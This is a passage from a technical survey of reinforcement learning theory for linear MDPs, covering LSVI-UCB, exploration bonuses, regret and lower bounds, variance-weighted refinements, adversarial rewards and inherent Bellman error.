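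The choice of representatives affects how errors spread. In the example, the backup for features (1, 0) equals 1.6 times the first of these numbers minus 0.6 times the second, so an error of 0.1 in each can become an error of 0.22. If the absolute values of these coefficients sum to at most L for every state-action pair, the basic algorithm needs about dL²/((1−γ)⁷ε²) samples to find a policy within ε of the best.

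The best case is when the representatives are anchors, meaning that every other pair's feature vector is a weighted average of theirs. The coefficients are then non-negative and sum to 1, so L = 1. In the example, pairs with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be anchors. Given anchors, a refined algorithm by Yang and Wang needs about d/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, which improves the bound by a factor of 10⁸ when γ = 0.99. They also embedded a tabular MDP with about d state-action pairs in a larger linear one to prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

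Some MDPs have more anchors than features, and the sample size then depends on the number of anchors. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model* (2021) relies on the same condition and suggests that people who learn features from data can choose them to satisfy it.

All of these bounds require a simulator. Jin and colleagues dispensed with it by adding exploration bonuses to LSVI, in an algorithm called LSVI-UCB.

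### Features must give valid probabilities

For an arbitrary φ, the formula φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(·) need not give a probability distribution. Proposition A.1 of Jin and colleagues lists what the definition implies for every pair (s,a):

φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(𝒮) = 1, and φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(B) ≥ 0 for every measurable set B of states.

The equation means that all feature vectors lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d−1. With a single feature, the hyperplane is a point, so the feature must have the same value at every state-action pair. This excludes both earlier examples in which LSVI or value iteration failed, because their single feature varied. The convergent variant of the two-state example, whose feature is 2 in both states, fits the factorisation with μ(x₂) = ½.

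Including a constant feature makes the equation easy to satisfy, but the inequality is harder. Suppose the features are (1, t), where t is a measured quantity such as speed. The probability of each next state then has the form α + βt. Any sloping line falls below zero somewhere, so if t could be any real number, β would have to be zero and t could not affect the transitions. If t stays between 0 and 1, every next-state distribution is a mixture of the one at t = 0 and the one at t = 1, like the mixtures of A and B above.

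The restriction disappears when H = 1, because there are no transitions to model. The linear MDP then reduces to a linear bandit, a one-step problem that assumes only that the reward is linear in the features. Jin and colleagues note that the standard worst-case examples for linear bandits violate Proposition A.1, so linear bandit lower bounds do not apply directly to linear MDPs with H ≥ 2.

### The rank of the transition matrix

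Brantley and Kakade arrange the transition probabilities of one step in a matrix with a row for each of the SA state-action pairs and a column for each of the S next states. In a linear MDP, this matrix is the product of an SA-by-d matrix of features and a d-by-S matrix of the entries of μₕ, so its rank is at most d. In the worked example, every row is a mixture of A and B, so the rank is 2 regardless of the number of pairs.

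This severely restricts deterministic environments. If n state-action pairs lead with certainty to n distinct states, their rows each have a single 1, in different columns. The n rows are therefore linearly independent, and d must be at least n. In a chain of 50 states with deterministic left and right moves, every state has a move that leads to it, so a linear MDP needs at least 50 features. Osband and colleagues learned a chain of that length with ten features.

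The transition matrix can have high rank even when transitions are random. In Tetris, the next piece is random, but the player's move determines the board on which it appears. Moves that produce different boards lead to next-state distributions with no state in common, so these distributions are linearly independent. d would therefore have to be at least the number of boards that moves can produce, and the 22 standard features cannot make Tetris a linear MDP. LSVI still cleared thousands of rows with those features, so a method can be useful where the assumption fails, even though the guarantees based on it no longer apply.

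Low rank is not sufficient either, because the learner needs features in which the transition probabilities are linear. If the learner in the worked example received (1, φ₁²) instead of the proportions (φ₁, φ₂), the transition matrix would still have rank 2. But the probabilities are linear in φ₁, and across the three pairs in the table they are not linear in φ₁².

### Infinitely many unknowns

The factorisation limits how next-state distributions vary across state-action pairs, but it barely restricts the distributions themselves. In the worked example, if A and B can be any two distributions over a million states, μ has two million unknown entries. Jin and colleagues note that with infinitely many states, the transition model can have infinitely many degrees of freedom even when d is small.

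LSVI needs only the expected next value of the particular functions V that come up during the computation, so it does not have to learn such a model completely, which no algorithm can do from finitely many samples. For each V, these expected values depend on d unknown numbers, the entries of Σ μₕ(s′)V(s′), which ridge regression estimates directly from observed transitions. The required number of samples can therefore depend on d even though the size of the model depends on S.

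However, the functions V come from the data, so the statistical analysis has to cover every V that the algorithm might produce, not just one fixed V. This makes it harder than the analysis of a single regression, even though each backup is exactly linear.

### When linear transitions are necessary

Jin and colleagues also asked whether backups could stay linear without linear transitions. For a fixed policy π, the backup is

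(𝒯^πₕQ)(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + E[Q(s′,π(s′))].

Their Proposition 5.1 assumes there are finitely many states and each state has two actions with different feature vectors. Under these assumptions, if 𝒯^πₕ maps every linear function to a linear function for every policy π, the transition probabilities at step h must be linear in φ.

The proof isolates one next state at a time. Suppose a state x₀ has two actions, a₀ and a₁, whose features differ. Then some linear function Q satisfies Q(x₀,a₀) − Q(x₀,a₁) = 1. Suppose also that two policies differ only in x₀, where the first chooses a₀ and the second a₁. Subtracting the backup of Q under the second policy from the backup under the first cancels the rewards and the contributions of all next states except x₀, which leaves Pₕ(x₀|s,a). Both backups are linear in φ by assumption, so Pₕ(x₀|s,a) is too. Repeating the argument for every state gives the result.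 The rewards must also be linear, since the backup of the zero function is the reward.

The condition on the two actions cannot simply be dropped. Suppose the only feature equals 1 everywhere and every reward is zero. Then the linear functions are the constants, and the backup of a constant is a constant whatever the transitions are, so the inherent Bellman error is zero. But the MDP is linear in this feature only if every state-action pair has the same next-state distribution.

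The same example contradicts Yang and Wang's proposition that zero Bellman error and linear transitions are equivalent when the rewards lie in the class. Linear transitions imply zero Bellman error, but their proof of the converse works only if the value functions obtained from the class span all functions of the state, and in this example they span only the constant functions.

Proposition 5.1 also requires linear backups under every policy, which is more than value iteration needs. Jin and colleagues observed that their regret proof needs linear backups only for the value functions that LSVI-UCB can produce, a condition that can be weaker than linear transitions if φ has additional structure.

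### Linear mixture and low-rank MDPs

The linear mixture MDP, also called the linear kernel MDP, is a different model whose features depend on the next state as well: P(s′|s,a) = φ(s′|s,a)ᵀθ, with φ known and only the d numbers in θ unknown. Such a model might consist of several known simulators, mixed in unknown proportions. In the worked example of a linear MDP, by contrast, the proportions are known and the distributions A and B are not. *PC-PG* (2020) counts at most d parameters for the linear mixture model and S·d for the linear MDP.

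*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (Zhou, He and Gu, 2020) shows that neither linear MDPs nor linear mixture MDPs contain the other class. A linear MDP can mix unknown distributions over infinitely many states, which a linear mixture MDP cannot describe with finitely many parameters. The paper's example of a linear mixture MDP that is not a linear MDP has a state on the real line that moves forward by i with unknown probability θᵢ, plus Gaussian noise whose size depends on the action. Different starting states give infinitely many linearly independent next-state distributions, so no finite feature dimension d makes it a linear MDP.

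Linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs overlap. Brantley and Kakade give the example P(s′|s,a) = ψ(s′)ᵀWφ(s,a), with ψ and φ known and the d-by-d matrix W unknown. It is a linear MDP with d features and a linear mixture MDP with d² features. Tabular MDPs with S states and A actions also belong to both classes, with SA features as linear MDPs and S²A as linear mixture MDPs. An experiment in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) has 5 states and 10 actions, which gives 50 features as a linear MDP and 250 as a linear mixture MDP.

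The two assumptions also lead to different algorithms. In a linear mixture MDP, the expected next value is θᵀ Σ φ(s′|s,a)V(s′), so the regression features change with V, and the learner has to sum over next states to compute them. Q-functions need not be linear in any fixed feature map. But θ is the same for every V, which lets the learner combine information from different value functions into one estimate.

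A low-rank MDP has the same factorisation as a linear MDP, but the learner has to learn φ from data. Some papers also use "low-rank MDP" when φ is known.

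## 2019 to 2026: learning a linear MDP with exploration bonuses

Without a simulator, a learner has to decide which state-action pairs are worth reaching. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB, handles this by adding a bonus to the estimated value of any action whose features the data cover poorly. It was the first algorithm for linear MDPs with polynomial running time and sample complexity that worked without a simulator or further assumptions.

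### How LSVI-UCB works

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. At the start of episode k, the learner runs LSVI on its k−1 stored episodes, with one change. After the regression at each step h, it sets

Qₕ(s,a) = min{ φ(s,a)ᵀwₕ + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s,a)), H },

where wₕ is the vector of regression weights and Λₕ comes from the k−1 pairs visited at step h. The targets for step h−1 use this Qₕ in place of the plain linear estimate.

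It then plays the episode greedily, choosing the action with the largest Qₕ at each step, and stores the new transitions.

The square-root term is the bonus, and the constant β scales it. The quantity φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ is 1/m, where m is the effective number of samples in direction φ, so the bonus equals β/√m and shrinks like a standard error.

Suppose two actions have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learner has tried the first 99 times and the second never. With λ = 1 and β = 3, their bonuses are 0.3 and 3. The learner adds each bonus to the action's estimated value and picks the action with the higher total, without any randomness. If the first action's estimated value is 2, its total is 2.3. Ridge regression gives the untried direction a weight of zero, so the second action's total is 3 and the learner tries it. If the target is 1 each time, the second action's total is 2.62, 2.40 and 2.25 after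 one, two and three tries, so the learner returns to the first action after the third.

The bonuses also propagate backwards through the episode, because the target at step h contains Qₕ₊₁, which includes the bonus at step h+1. So an action can have a high estimated value because it leads to a state where the learner has little data. Random actions lack this guidance, which is why they failed on the 50-state chain.

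The cap at H discards excess optimism, since no policy can earn more than H. It also keeps every regression target at or below H+1, however large the bonuses are. Before there are any data, the bonus is β times the length of φ, which is at least 1/√d in a linear MDP because φᵀμₕ(𝒮) = 1 and μₕ(𝒮) has length at most √d. The theory sets β at about dH, so every action in every state starts at the cap. The bonus in any direction falls below H only after roughly d² effective samples in that direction.

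The learner needs memory of order d²H + dAT and running time of order d²AKT, where A is the number of actions. Neither depends on the number of states. Computing the regression targets takes most of the running time, because each episode changes Qₕ₊₁ and the learner must then recompute the target of every stored transition.

### Why β has to be about dH

The proof needs the bonus to exceed the regression error at every state-action pair. The main source of this error is noise, because the regression target contains Vₕ₊₁(s′) at one random next state s′, while the Bellman backup contains the average of Vₕ₊₁ over next states. Here Vₕ₊₁(s) is the maximum of Qₕ₊₁(s,a) over actions a.

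If Vₕ₊₁ were fixed in advance, the bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues would imply that the noise shifts the prediction by at most about H√d · √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ), ignoring logarithms. But the learner computes Vₕ₊₁ using transitions at step h+1 that start from the same states where the transitions at step h end. Vₕ₊₁ may therefore be too high at exactly the next states in the data, and then the noise no longer averages to zero.

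Jin and colleagues get around this by proving the bound for all value functions that the algorithm could possibly produce. Every one of them has the form

V(s) = min{ max over a of [ φ(s,a)ᵀw + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)) ], H }

for some vector w and matrix Λ. There are infinitely many such functions, but a finite list can come within a small distance ε of each of them at every state. Such a list is an ε-cover. If the cover has N members, the fixed-function bound can hold for all of them at once, at the price of adding log N to the squared error. With λ = 1 and failure probability p, the squared noise factor is then at most

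4H² [ (d/2) log(1+k) + log(N/p) ] + 8k²ε².

The size of the cover depends on how many numbers describe a function. The vector w has d entries and the matrix has d², which gives

log N ≤ d log(1 + 4L/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d β²/ε²),

where L bounds the length of w. Taking ε = dH/k makes the last term of the squared error about d²H², the same order as the rest. The square root is about dH, and so β = c·dH√ι, where c is a constant and ι = log(2dT/p). There is a circularity here, because the class of functions depends on β and β depends on the size of the class. It is harmless because β enters log N only through a logarithm, so a large enough c satisfies both requirements.

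The d² in log N comes entirely from the bonus. With d = 20, the bonus's matrix contributes 400 parameters and the vector w contributes 20. Without the bonus, w alone would describe each function, log N would be about d, and β could be about H√d. Accounting for the bonus in log N therefore makes the bonus larger by a factor of √d, and it took three more years to remove that factor.

### From visited pairs to unvisited ones

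Bounding the noise leaves a weighted average of exact expected values at the visited pairs. The learner needs the expected value at some other pair (s,a), which it may never have visited. Linear transitions close this gap. If (sᵢ,aᵢ) are the visited pairs and φᵢ their features, then E[V(s′)] at (sᵢ,aᵢ) is φᵢᵀv, where v = Σ μₕ(s′)V(s′) is the same vector for every pair. The regression therefore returns

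φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹ [ Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ ] v = φ(s,a)ᵀv − λφ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹v.

The first term on the right is the exact expected value at (s,a). The second is the bias from λ, which is at most of order H√d · √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ), so the bonus covers it too. Since V contains a square root and a cap, linear Bellman completeness alone would not justify this step.

As in plain LSVI, the learner never estimates the transition model. In effect, the regression replaces Pₕ(·|s,a) with weights on the next states in the data. The weighted sum of V over those states approaches the true expected value for every V in the class above, even if the weights never come close to the full distribution. Jin and colleagues call the algorithm "model-free" in this sense.

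### Optimism and the regret bound

So with high probability, the estimate at step h, before the bonus and cap are applied, differs from the exact backup of the estimate at step h+1 by at most the bonus.

First, the estimates are optimistic, meaning that Qₕ is never below Q∗ₕ. The proof is by backward induction. If Qₕ₊₁ is at least Q∗ₕ₊₁ everywhere, then the exact backup of Qₕ₊₁ is at least Q∗ₕ, and the bonus covers any amount by which the regression underestimates that backup. Capping the estimate at H preserves optimism because Q∗ₕ never exceeds H.

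The second consequence concerns the regret of an episode. By optimism, it is at most the difference between the estimated value of the starting state and the value of the policy that the learner actually plays. At each step, the regression can overestimate by up to one bonus, and the algorithm adds another. Following the path of the episode and adding these up gives

regret of the episode ≤ Σₕ 2β√(φₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φₕ) + noise with mean zero,

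where φₕ is the feature vector of the pair visited at step h. The errors of different steps add up instead of multiplying. A naive adaptation of linear bandit algorithms, according to Jin and colleagues, would have regret exponential in H.

The learner only loses much in an episode if it visits directions with large bonuses, and each visit shrinks the bonus in that direction. By the bound on uncertain directions given earlier, the sum of φₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φₕ over K episodes is at most 2dι for each step h, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the square roots is at most √(2dKι). Multiplying by 2β and by the H steps gives an order of

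dH · H · √(dK) = √(d³H⁴K) = √(d³H³T),

up to logarithmic factors. The random noise adds only about H√T. This is the main theorem: with probability at least 1−p, LSVI-UCB has regret Õ(√(d³H³T)), where Õ hides logarithms. It holds even if an adversary picks the starting state of each episode. The number of states does not appear, and neither does the number of actions.

For d = 20 and H = 10, and with constants and logarithms left out, the bound is about 8,900√K. A learner can never lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound says nothing until K reaches about 800,000. By the conversion from regret to sample complexity given earlier, an ε-optimal policy takes about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. (Jin and colleagues print d³H³/ε², but their regret bound gives one more factor of H.)

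### When the MDP is only nearly linear

No real environment is likely to satisfy the linear MDP assumption exactly. Jin and colleagues call an MDP ζ-approximately linear if some μₕ and θₕ satisfy, for every state, action and step,

‖Pₕ(·|s,a) − φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(·)‖_TV ≤ ζ and |rₕ(s,a) − φ(s,a)ᵀθₕ| ≤ ζ.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states. The parameter ζ measures misspecification, the amount by which the modelling assumption fails. With ζ = 0.01, the linear model's probability of landing in any set of states is off by at most one percentage point.

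Misspecification shifts each regression target by up to 2Hζ, and these shifts need not average out as noise does. In the worst case, errors of size B in k targets move the prediction by B√(dk · φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Over the pairs in the data, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ averages at most d/k, so the typical worst-case shift is about dB, however large k becomes. To stay optimistic up to a small error, the learner increases β with the episode number:

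βₖ = c · (d√ι + ζ√(kd)) · H.

The regret is then Õ(√(d³H³T) + ζdHT). The second term grows linearly with the number of steps T. It adds about ζdH² per episode, and more data cannot reduce that amount.

With d = 20 and H = 10, ζdH² is 2,000ζ. At ζ = 0.001, the guarantee allows a per-episode loss of 2 out of a possible 10 that never shrinks, however long the algorithm runs. At ζ = 0.005, the allowed loss reaches 10, so any policy satisfies the bound. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ζ is at most a few thousandths in a problem of this modest size, and it requires a smaller ζ in larger problems.

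Experimental results look much better than the theorem's worst case. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (Wang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) tests two variants of LSVI-UCB on a small linear MDP, altered so that each action sends the learner to an unrelated state with a probability of up to ζ that depends on the action. Both variants still performed reasonably well at ζ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. But these corruptions were random, while the theorem covers errors arranged to mislead the regression as much as possible. The experiment shows that errors do not always take this worst-case form, but it provides little evidence about how often they do in practice.

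The formula for βₖ also requires the learner to know ζ. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement. The regret of its algorithm still grows in proportion to K times the larger of the true misspecification and a tolerance set by the user, but the algorithm's memory and its computing time per episode stay bounded as K grows. Lower bounds are needed to determine the most approximation error that any algorithm can handle.

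### The lower bound and the missing √(dH)

Jin and colleagues did not know whether √(d³H³T) was the best possible rate. With d = SA, the tabular lower bound gives √(dH²T), which is smaller by a factor of d√H. They expected better bonuses to remove the √H but were less sure about the dependence on d, since the standard hard examples for linear bandits do not carry over.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) constructs a hard example in which the learner moves along a chain. At each step h it picks an action a, a vector of d−1 signs, and with probability δ + ⟨μₕ,a⟩ it jumps to a state that gives a reward at every remaining step of the episode. The vector μₕ is hidden, has small entries, and differs from step to step. A jump in the first half of the chain yields a total reward of order H, so each of the first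 H/2 steps is a separate linear bandit problem with rewards of that size. The regret on each is at least of order dH√(Kδ).

If δ is about 1/H, the learner has a fair chance of passing through the whole first half, so all H/2 problems matter. The total is then

(H/2) · dH√(K/H) ≈ d√(H³K) = dH√T.

The example was built for linear mixture MDPs, but the learner can be in only two states at each step, which let Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári also write its transition probabilities in the form of a linear MDP. The lower bound therefore applies to both models.

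LSVI-UCB has regret of order √(d³H⁴K) and the lower bound is d√(H³K), so they differ by a factor of √(dH). For d = 20 and H = 10, this is √200, or about 14. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the factor multiplying √K in the regret, so matching the lower bound would reduce that number by a factor of 200.

### Variance weights and rare updates

Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trace the gap to two sources. The √H arises because LSVI-UCB sizes its bonus by the range of the next-state value, which is H, while the actual fluctuations are smaller. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H². This variance is the sum of the variances from the H steps, so a typical step contributes a variance of about H, or a standard deviation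 of √H rather than H.

To benefit from this, the learner divides each squared error in the regression by an estimate of that observation's variance, so that less noisy observations count for more. It can estimate the variance with another regression. In a linear MDP, the expected value of V² is linear in φ for the same reason that the expected value of V is, and the variance is the expected value of V² minus the square of the expected value of V.

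The √d comes from the ε-cover. The remedy, borrowed from the tabular literature, is to split the estimated value function into two parts:

Vₖ = V∗ + (Vₖ − V∗).

V∗ does not depend on the data, so the fixed-function bound applies to it without a cover. The difference Vₖ − V∗ still needs the cover because it depends on the data, but it shrinks as the learner improves. For large K, its contribution is negligible even after multiplication by the extra factor.

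This plan is difficult because the learner sets each observation's weight in the episode when it makes the observation, and the weight must remain valid for every later value function. The variance of Vₖ − V∗ must therefore stay within its earlier bound. The natural way to ensure this is to keep the value estimates from rising between episodes, but in ordinary regression new data can raise an estimate.

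Hu and colleagues tried to solve this with a second, "over-optimistic" value function that was meant to stay above all later estimates. The proof in their conference paper was wrong because one inequality assumed an ordering between the estimates of different episodes that does not hold in general. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, by He, Zhao and colleagues (2023), explains the error. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022), in *VOQL*, found it independently. Hu and colleagues later added an erratum that acknowledges the mistake, credits the other two groups with the first optimal results, and repairs the algorithm with He and colleagues' method.

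That method, LSVI-UCB++, forces the estimates down by setting each new Q-function to the minimum of the new estimate and the previous one. If it did this after every episode, each value function would be a minimum of K functions after K episodes, and log N would grow by a factor of K. So the learner updates its Q-functions only when the determinant of one of the weighted matrices Λₕ has doubled since the last update. The determinant measures how well the data cover all directions together, and it can double only about d log K times at each of the H steps. With d = 20, H = 10 and a million episodes, that means a few thousand updates. Updating less often also changes the running time from order d²AHK² to d⁴H³AK, which is faster once K exceeds d²H², or 40,000 in this case.

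LSVI-UCB++ also maintains a pessimistic value function below V∗, so the distance between the optimistic and pessimistic functions bounds the unknown Vₖ − V∗. VOQL, by Agarwal and colleagues, keeps the over-optimistic function and adds an over-pessimistic one, both from unweighted regressions. In some episodes it plays the greedy policy of the over-optimistic function, which fixes the flaw but slightly increases regret. VOQL also works for nonlinear function classes. ELEANOR, a 2020 algorithm that doesn't use bonuses, had already removed the extra √d, but it is not computationally efficient.

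The table converts all bounds to K episodes with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and omits constants and logarithms. The last two columns use d = 20 and H = 10.

| Result | Regret | Growing term | Fixed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB, Jin and colleagues | √(d³H⁴K) | 8,944√K | none |
| LSVI-UCB++, He and colleagues | d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ | 632√K | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| VOQL, Agarwal and colleagues | d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁶ | 632√K | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
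| Lower bound, Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári | d√(H³K) | 632√K | none |

For large K, the optimal rate for linear MDPs is thus known up to logarithmic factors, and efficient algorithms attain it. But in this example, the bound for VOQL drops below the bound for LSVI-UCB only after about 6 × 10¹⁹ episodes, and the bound for LSVI-UCB++ does so only after about 2 × 10²⁶. LSVI-UCB, the oldest of the three algorithms, therefore has the strongest guarantee at any number of episodes that a computer could simulate. The thresholds are probably artefacts of the proofs, since nobody has shown that the algorithms themselves need so much data.

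### Rewards chosen by an adversary

So far the expected rewards have been the same in every episode. In an adversarial MDP, an adversary may choose a new reward function for each episode, while the transition probabilities stay fixed and unknown. The rewards remain linear in φ, with a vector θ that may change from episode to episode. The learner competes with the single policy that would have earned the most reward over all K episodes.

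LSVI-UCB is unsuited to this problem because it always plays the greedy action. With a single step and two actions, an adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can predict its choice in each episode and put a reward of 1 on the other action. The learner then earns nothing over K episodes, while always playing one of the two actions would have earned at least K/2. The learner therefore has to randomise. A common method is policy optimisation, which multiplies the probability of each action by exp(αQ(s,a)) after each evaluation and rescales, with a small α so that the policy changes slowly.

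The problem's difficulty depends on what the learner observes. Under full information, the learner sees the entire reward function after each episode, so only the transitions are uncertain. The first bound for linear MDPs in this setting grew as K^(3/4). *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave the first efficient algorithm with the optimal √K rate for an adversary who fixes all the rewards in advance, and later work extended this rate to adversaries who react to the learner. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the rewards it receives. He (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* that the reward at one visited state-action pair generally does not determine the vector θ. The learner also cannot estimate θ by averaging over episodes, because θ may change from one episode to the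 next.

Progress under bandit feedback was slow. The first regret bound without a simulator or special assumptions, from 2021, grew as K^(14/15). Later algorithms lowered this to K^(8/9), K^(6/7) and, in 2024, K^(3/4). For a million episodes, these four rates are about 400,000, 215,000, 139,000 and 32,000 respectively, compared with 1,000 for √K. The 2024 work also reached √K, but with a method that cannot run in practice because it treats each of exponentially many policies as a separate option.

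*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, October 2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm with √K regret. The algorithm uses the fact that the expected reward of an episode is linear in the expected features that a policy visits. Stacking those expected features for all H steps gives one vector of dH numbers per policy. Choosing a policy then amounts to choosing a vector from the achievable set, which is a linear bandit problem with dH dimensions. But this set depends on the unknown transitions, so the learner does not know which vectors are achievable.

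The algorithm keeps a convex set that, with high probability, contains all the achievable vectors. In each episode it picks 2dH test points from a distribution over this set that favours points with good past rewards. For each test point, it searches for a mixture of policies whose average feature vector is close to that point. If the search fails, the algorithm can conclude from the data that the point is not achievable, so it cuts the point off with a hyperplane and restarts its preparation for the episode. Once every test point has a matching mixture, it draws one of the policies at random and plays it. The number of cuts is polynomial, so the algorithm always reaches this stage. The learner needs to observe only the total reward of the episode. The expected regret is Õ(d⁵H^(9/2)√K).

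A month later, Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, reached the √K rate with a different method. Earlier efficient methods had to freeze each policy for about √K episodes to measure which features it visits, which caused the K^(3/4) rate. Kulkarni and colleagues keep updating the policy and use later episodes to measure the old one. Because later policies choose actions with different probabilities, the method accepts or rejects each later trajectory at random so that the accepted ones have the same distribution as trajectories of the old policy. The unknown transition probabilities cancel, so the acceptance probability depends only on how likely the two policies were to take the observed actions. The method accepts enough trajectories as long as the policy changes slowly.

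The November bound is Õ(d³H⁴√K), and it holds with high probability, not just on average. The algorithm's updates have closed formulas, whereas the October algorithm solves on the order of K² optimisation problems. The lower bound of Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári applies here too, so √K is the right rate and only the powers of d and H remain open. For d = 20 and H = 10, the November bound is about 126,000 times the lower bound, and it improves on the 2024 bound of d^(3/2)H³K^(3/4) only after about 6 × 10¹¹ episodes.

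## 2020: low inherent Bellman error and how it generalises the linear MDP

LSVI-UCB and its successors need linear transitions because their value estimates contain bonuses and caps. Plain LSVI backs up only linear functions, so it can work under a weaker condition. This would be useful because linear transitions rule out Tetris with its 22 features and any long deterministic chain with few features. Munos and Szepesvári had used inherent Bellman error for learning with a simulator. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) redefined it for a learner that has to explore.

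### The 2020 definition

Each step h has its own feature map φₕ. A weight vector w gives the Q-function Q_w(s,a) = φₕ(s,a)ᵀw and the state values V_w(s) = max over a of φₕ(s,a)ᵀw. Let ℬₕ be the set of weights for which |φₕ(s,a)ᵀw| is at most a fixed bound D at every state-action pair. The inherent Bellman error ℐ is the largest value, over all steps h, of

sup over w in ℬₕ₊₁ of inf over w′ in ℬₕ of sup over (s,a) of |φₕ(s,a)ᵀw′ − (𝒯ₕQ_w)(s,a)|.

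The innermost supremum is the largest error over all state-action pairs when w′ approximates the backup of Q_w. The infimum is over the choice of w′, and the outer supremum is over the next-step functions whose backups must be fitted. If ℐ = 0.01, then for every allowed linear function at step h+1, some linear function at step h matches its backup to within 0.01 at every state-action pair.

The bound D keeps ℐ finite. Without it, ℐ would be infinite in the two-state example, as the 2008 error was. With the bound and no discounting, the largest allowed weight gives x₁ the value D/2 and x₂ the value D. Backing up these values gives D in both states, but no allowed weight can give x₁ more than D/2, so ℐ = D/2.

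Even in a linear MDP, adding a reward can push a backup above a fixed D. Zanette and colleagues therefore allow all weights when they compare ℐ = 0 with other assumptions, and the comparisons below do the same except where a bound is stated. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) keeps a bound but leaves the reward out of the backup and separately assumes that the reward is linear. Some papers also limit the length of w, which narrows the class of MDPs further.

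### Differences from the 2008 version

| | 2008 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | State values V | Q-functions |
| Size of an error | Weighted average over a distribution μ | Largest error at any state-action pair |
| Horizon | Discounted, one class for all rounds | H steps, one class per step |

Linear MDPs satisfy the condition because it is stated for Q-functions rather than state-value functions. In a linear MDP, the backup of a state-value function is the maximum of φ(s,a)ᵀw over current actions. A maximum of linear functions has kinks, so a class of linear state-value functions is usually not closed under the backup. The backup of a Q-function does not maximise over the current action, so it stays linear in φ(s,a).

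The change of norm makes the condition stricter. In the undiscounted two-state example, if the fit may use any weight, the smallest possible worst-case error is 0.67|w|, close to the root-mean-square error of 0.63|w| found earlier for uniform μ. But if μ gives x₁ a probability of only 0.01, the root-mean-square error drops to 0.1|w|, while the worst-case error stays the same. Under the 2008 definition, choosing a μ that rarely produces the states with large errors can make the overall error small, but it increases the concentrability coefficient. The 2020 definition has no μ, so its guarantee holds whichever states the learner visits. That suits exploration, where the distribution of the data changes with every new policy.

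Jamieson uses a version halfway between the two, with Q-functions and a finite horizon but an average over the data distribution at each step.

### What zero error says about the MDP

Suppose ℐ = 0. The backup of the zero function is the reward, so some vector θₕ satisfies rₕ(s,a) = φₕ(s,a)ᵀθₕ, and rewards are linear. For any other w there is a w′ with

φₕ(s,a)ᵀw′ = rₕ(s,a) + E[V_w(s′)].

Subtracting the reward gives E[V_w(s′)] = φₕ(s,a)ᵀ(w′ − θₕ), so the expected next value is linear in φₕ whenever the value function is a maximum of linear functions. Reversing the steps shows that this property and linear rewards together imply ℐ = 0, so the two conditions are equivalent to ℐ = 0.

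The two assumptions differ in that a linear MDP requires E[V(s′)] to be linear in the features for every bounded V. Its linear model must therefore give the correct probability of each individual next state, whereas with ℐ = 0 the model only has to give the correct values for certain averages. Qiao, Yin and Wang (2023), in *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs*, describe the linear MDP as the special case with ℐ = 0 and the same features at every step, apart from the scale of the rewards.

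The size of the difference depends on the features of the next step. Expectations add, so if E[V_w(s′)] is linear for every w, then E[V(s′)] is linear for every weighted sum V of these functions. Suppose the next step has finitely many states and tabular features. Giving weight 1 to every action in state x and weight 0 to everything else makes V_w equal to 1 in x and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value is the probability of moving to x, so transitions must be linear. At the other extreme, a single constant feature allows any transitions, as in the earlier example.

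Similarly, a ζ-approximately linear MDP has ℐ of at most about (2H+1)ζ, provided that the bound D does not interfere, because the reward can be off by up to ζ and the expected next value by up to 2Hζ. There is no bound in the other direction, as the next example shows.

### A walk on a line

Zanette and colleagues separate the two assumptions with an example in which the states lie on a line, with N states on each side of a starting state 0. An episode lasts H = N+1 steps. At each step the learner moves one state left (action −1), stays (0) or moves one state right (+1), and the move always succeeds. At step h it must therefore be between states −(h−1) and h−1. Every reward is zero except at the last step, when moving right from state N gives r₊ and moving left from state −N gives r₋. To collect either reward, the learner must move in the same direction at every step.

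Two features mark the outermost moves:

- φₕ(s,a) = (1, 0) if s = h−1 and a = +1,
- φₕ(s,a) = (0, 1) if s = −(h−1) and a = −1,
- φₕ(s,a) = (0, 0) for every other pair.

(The paper prints the features one state further out, where the learner cannot be. The argument also covers only reachable states, so the states at step h are the 2h−1 just described.)

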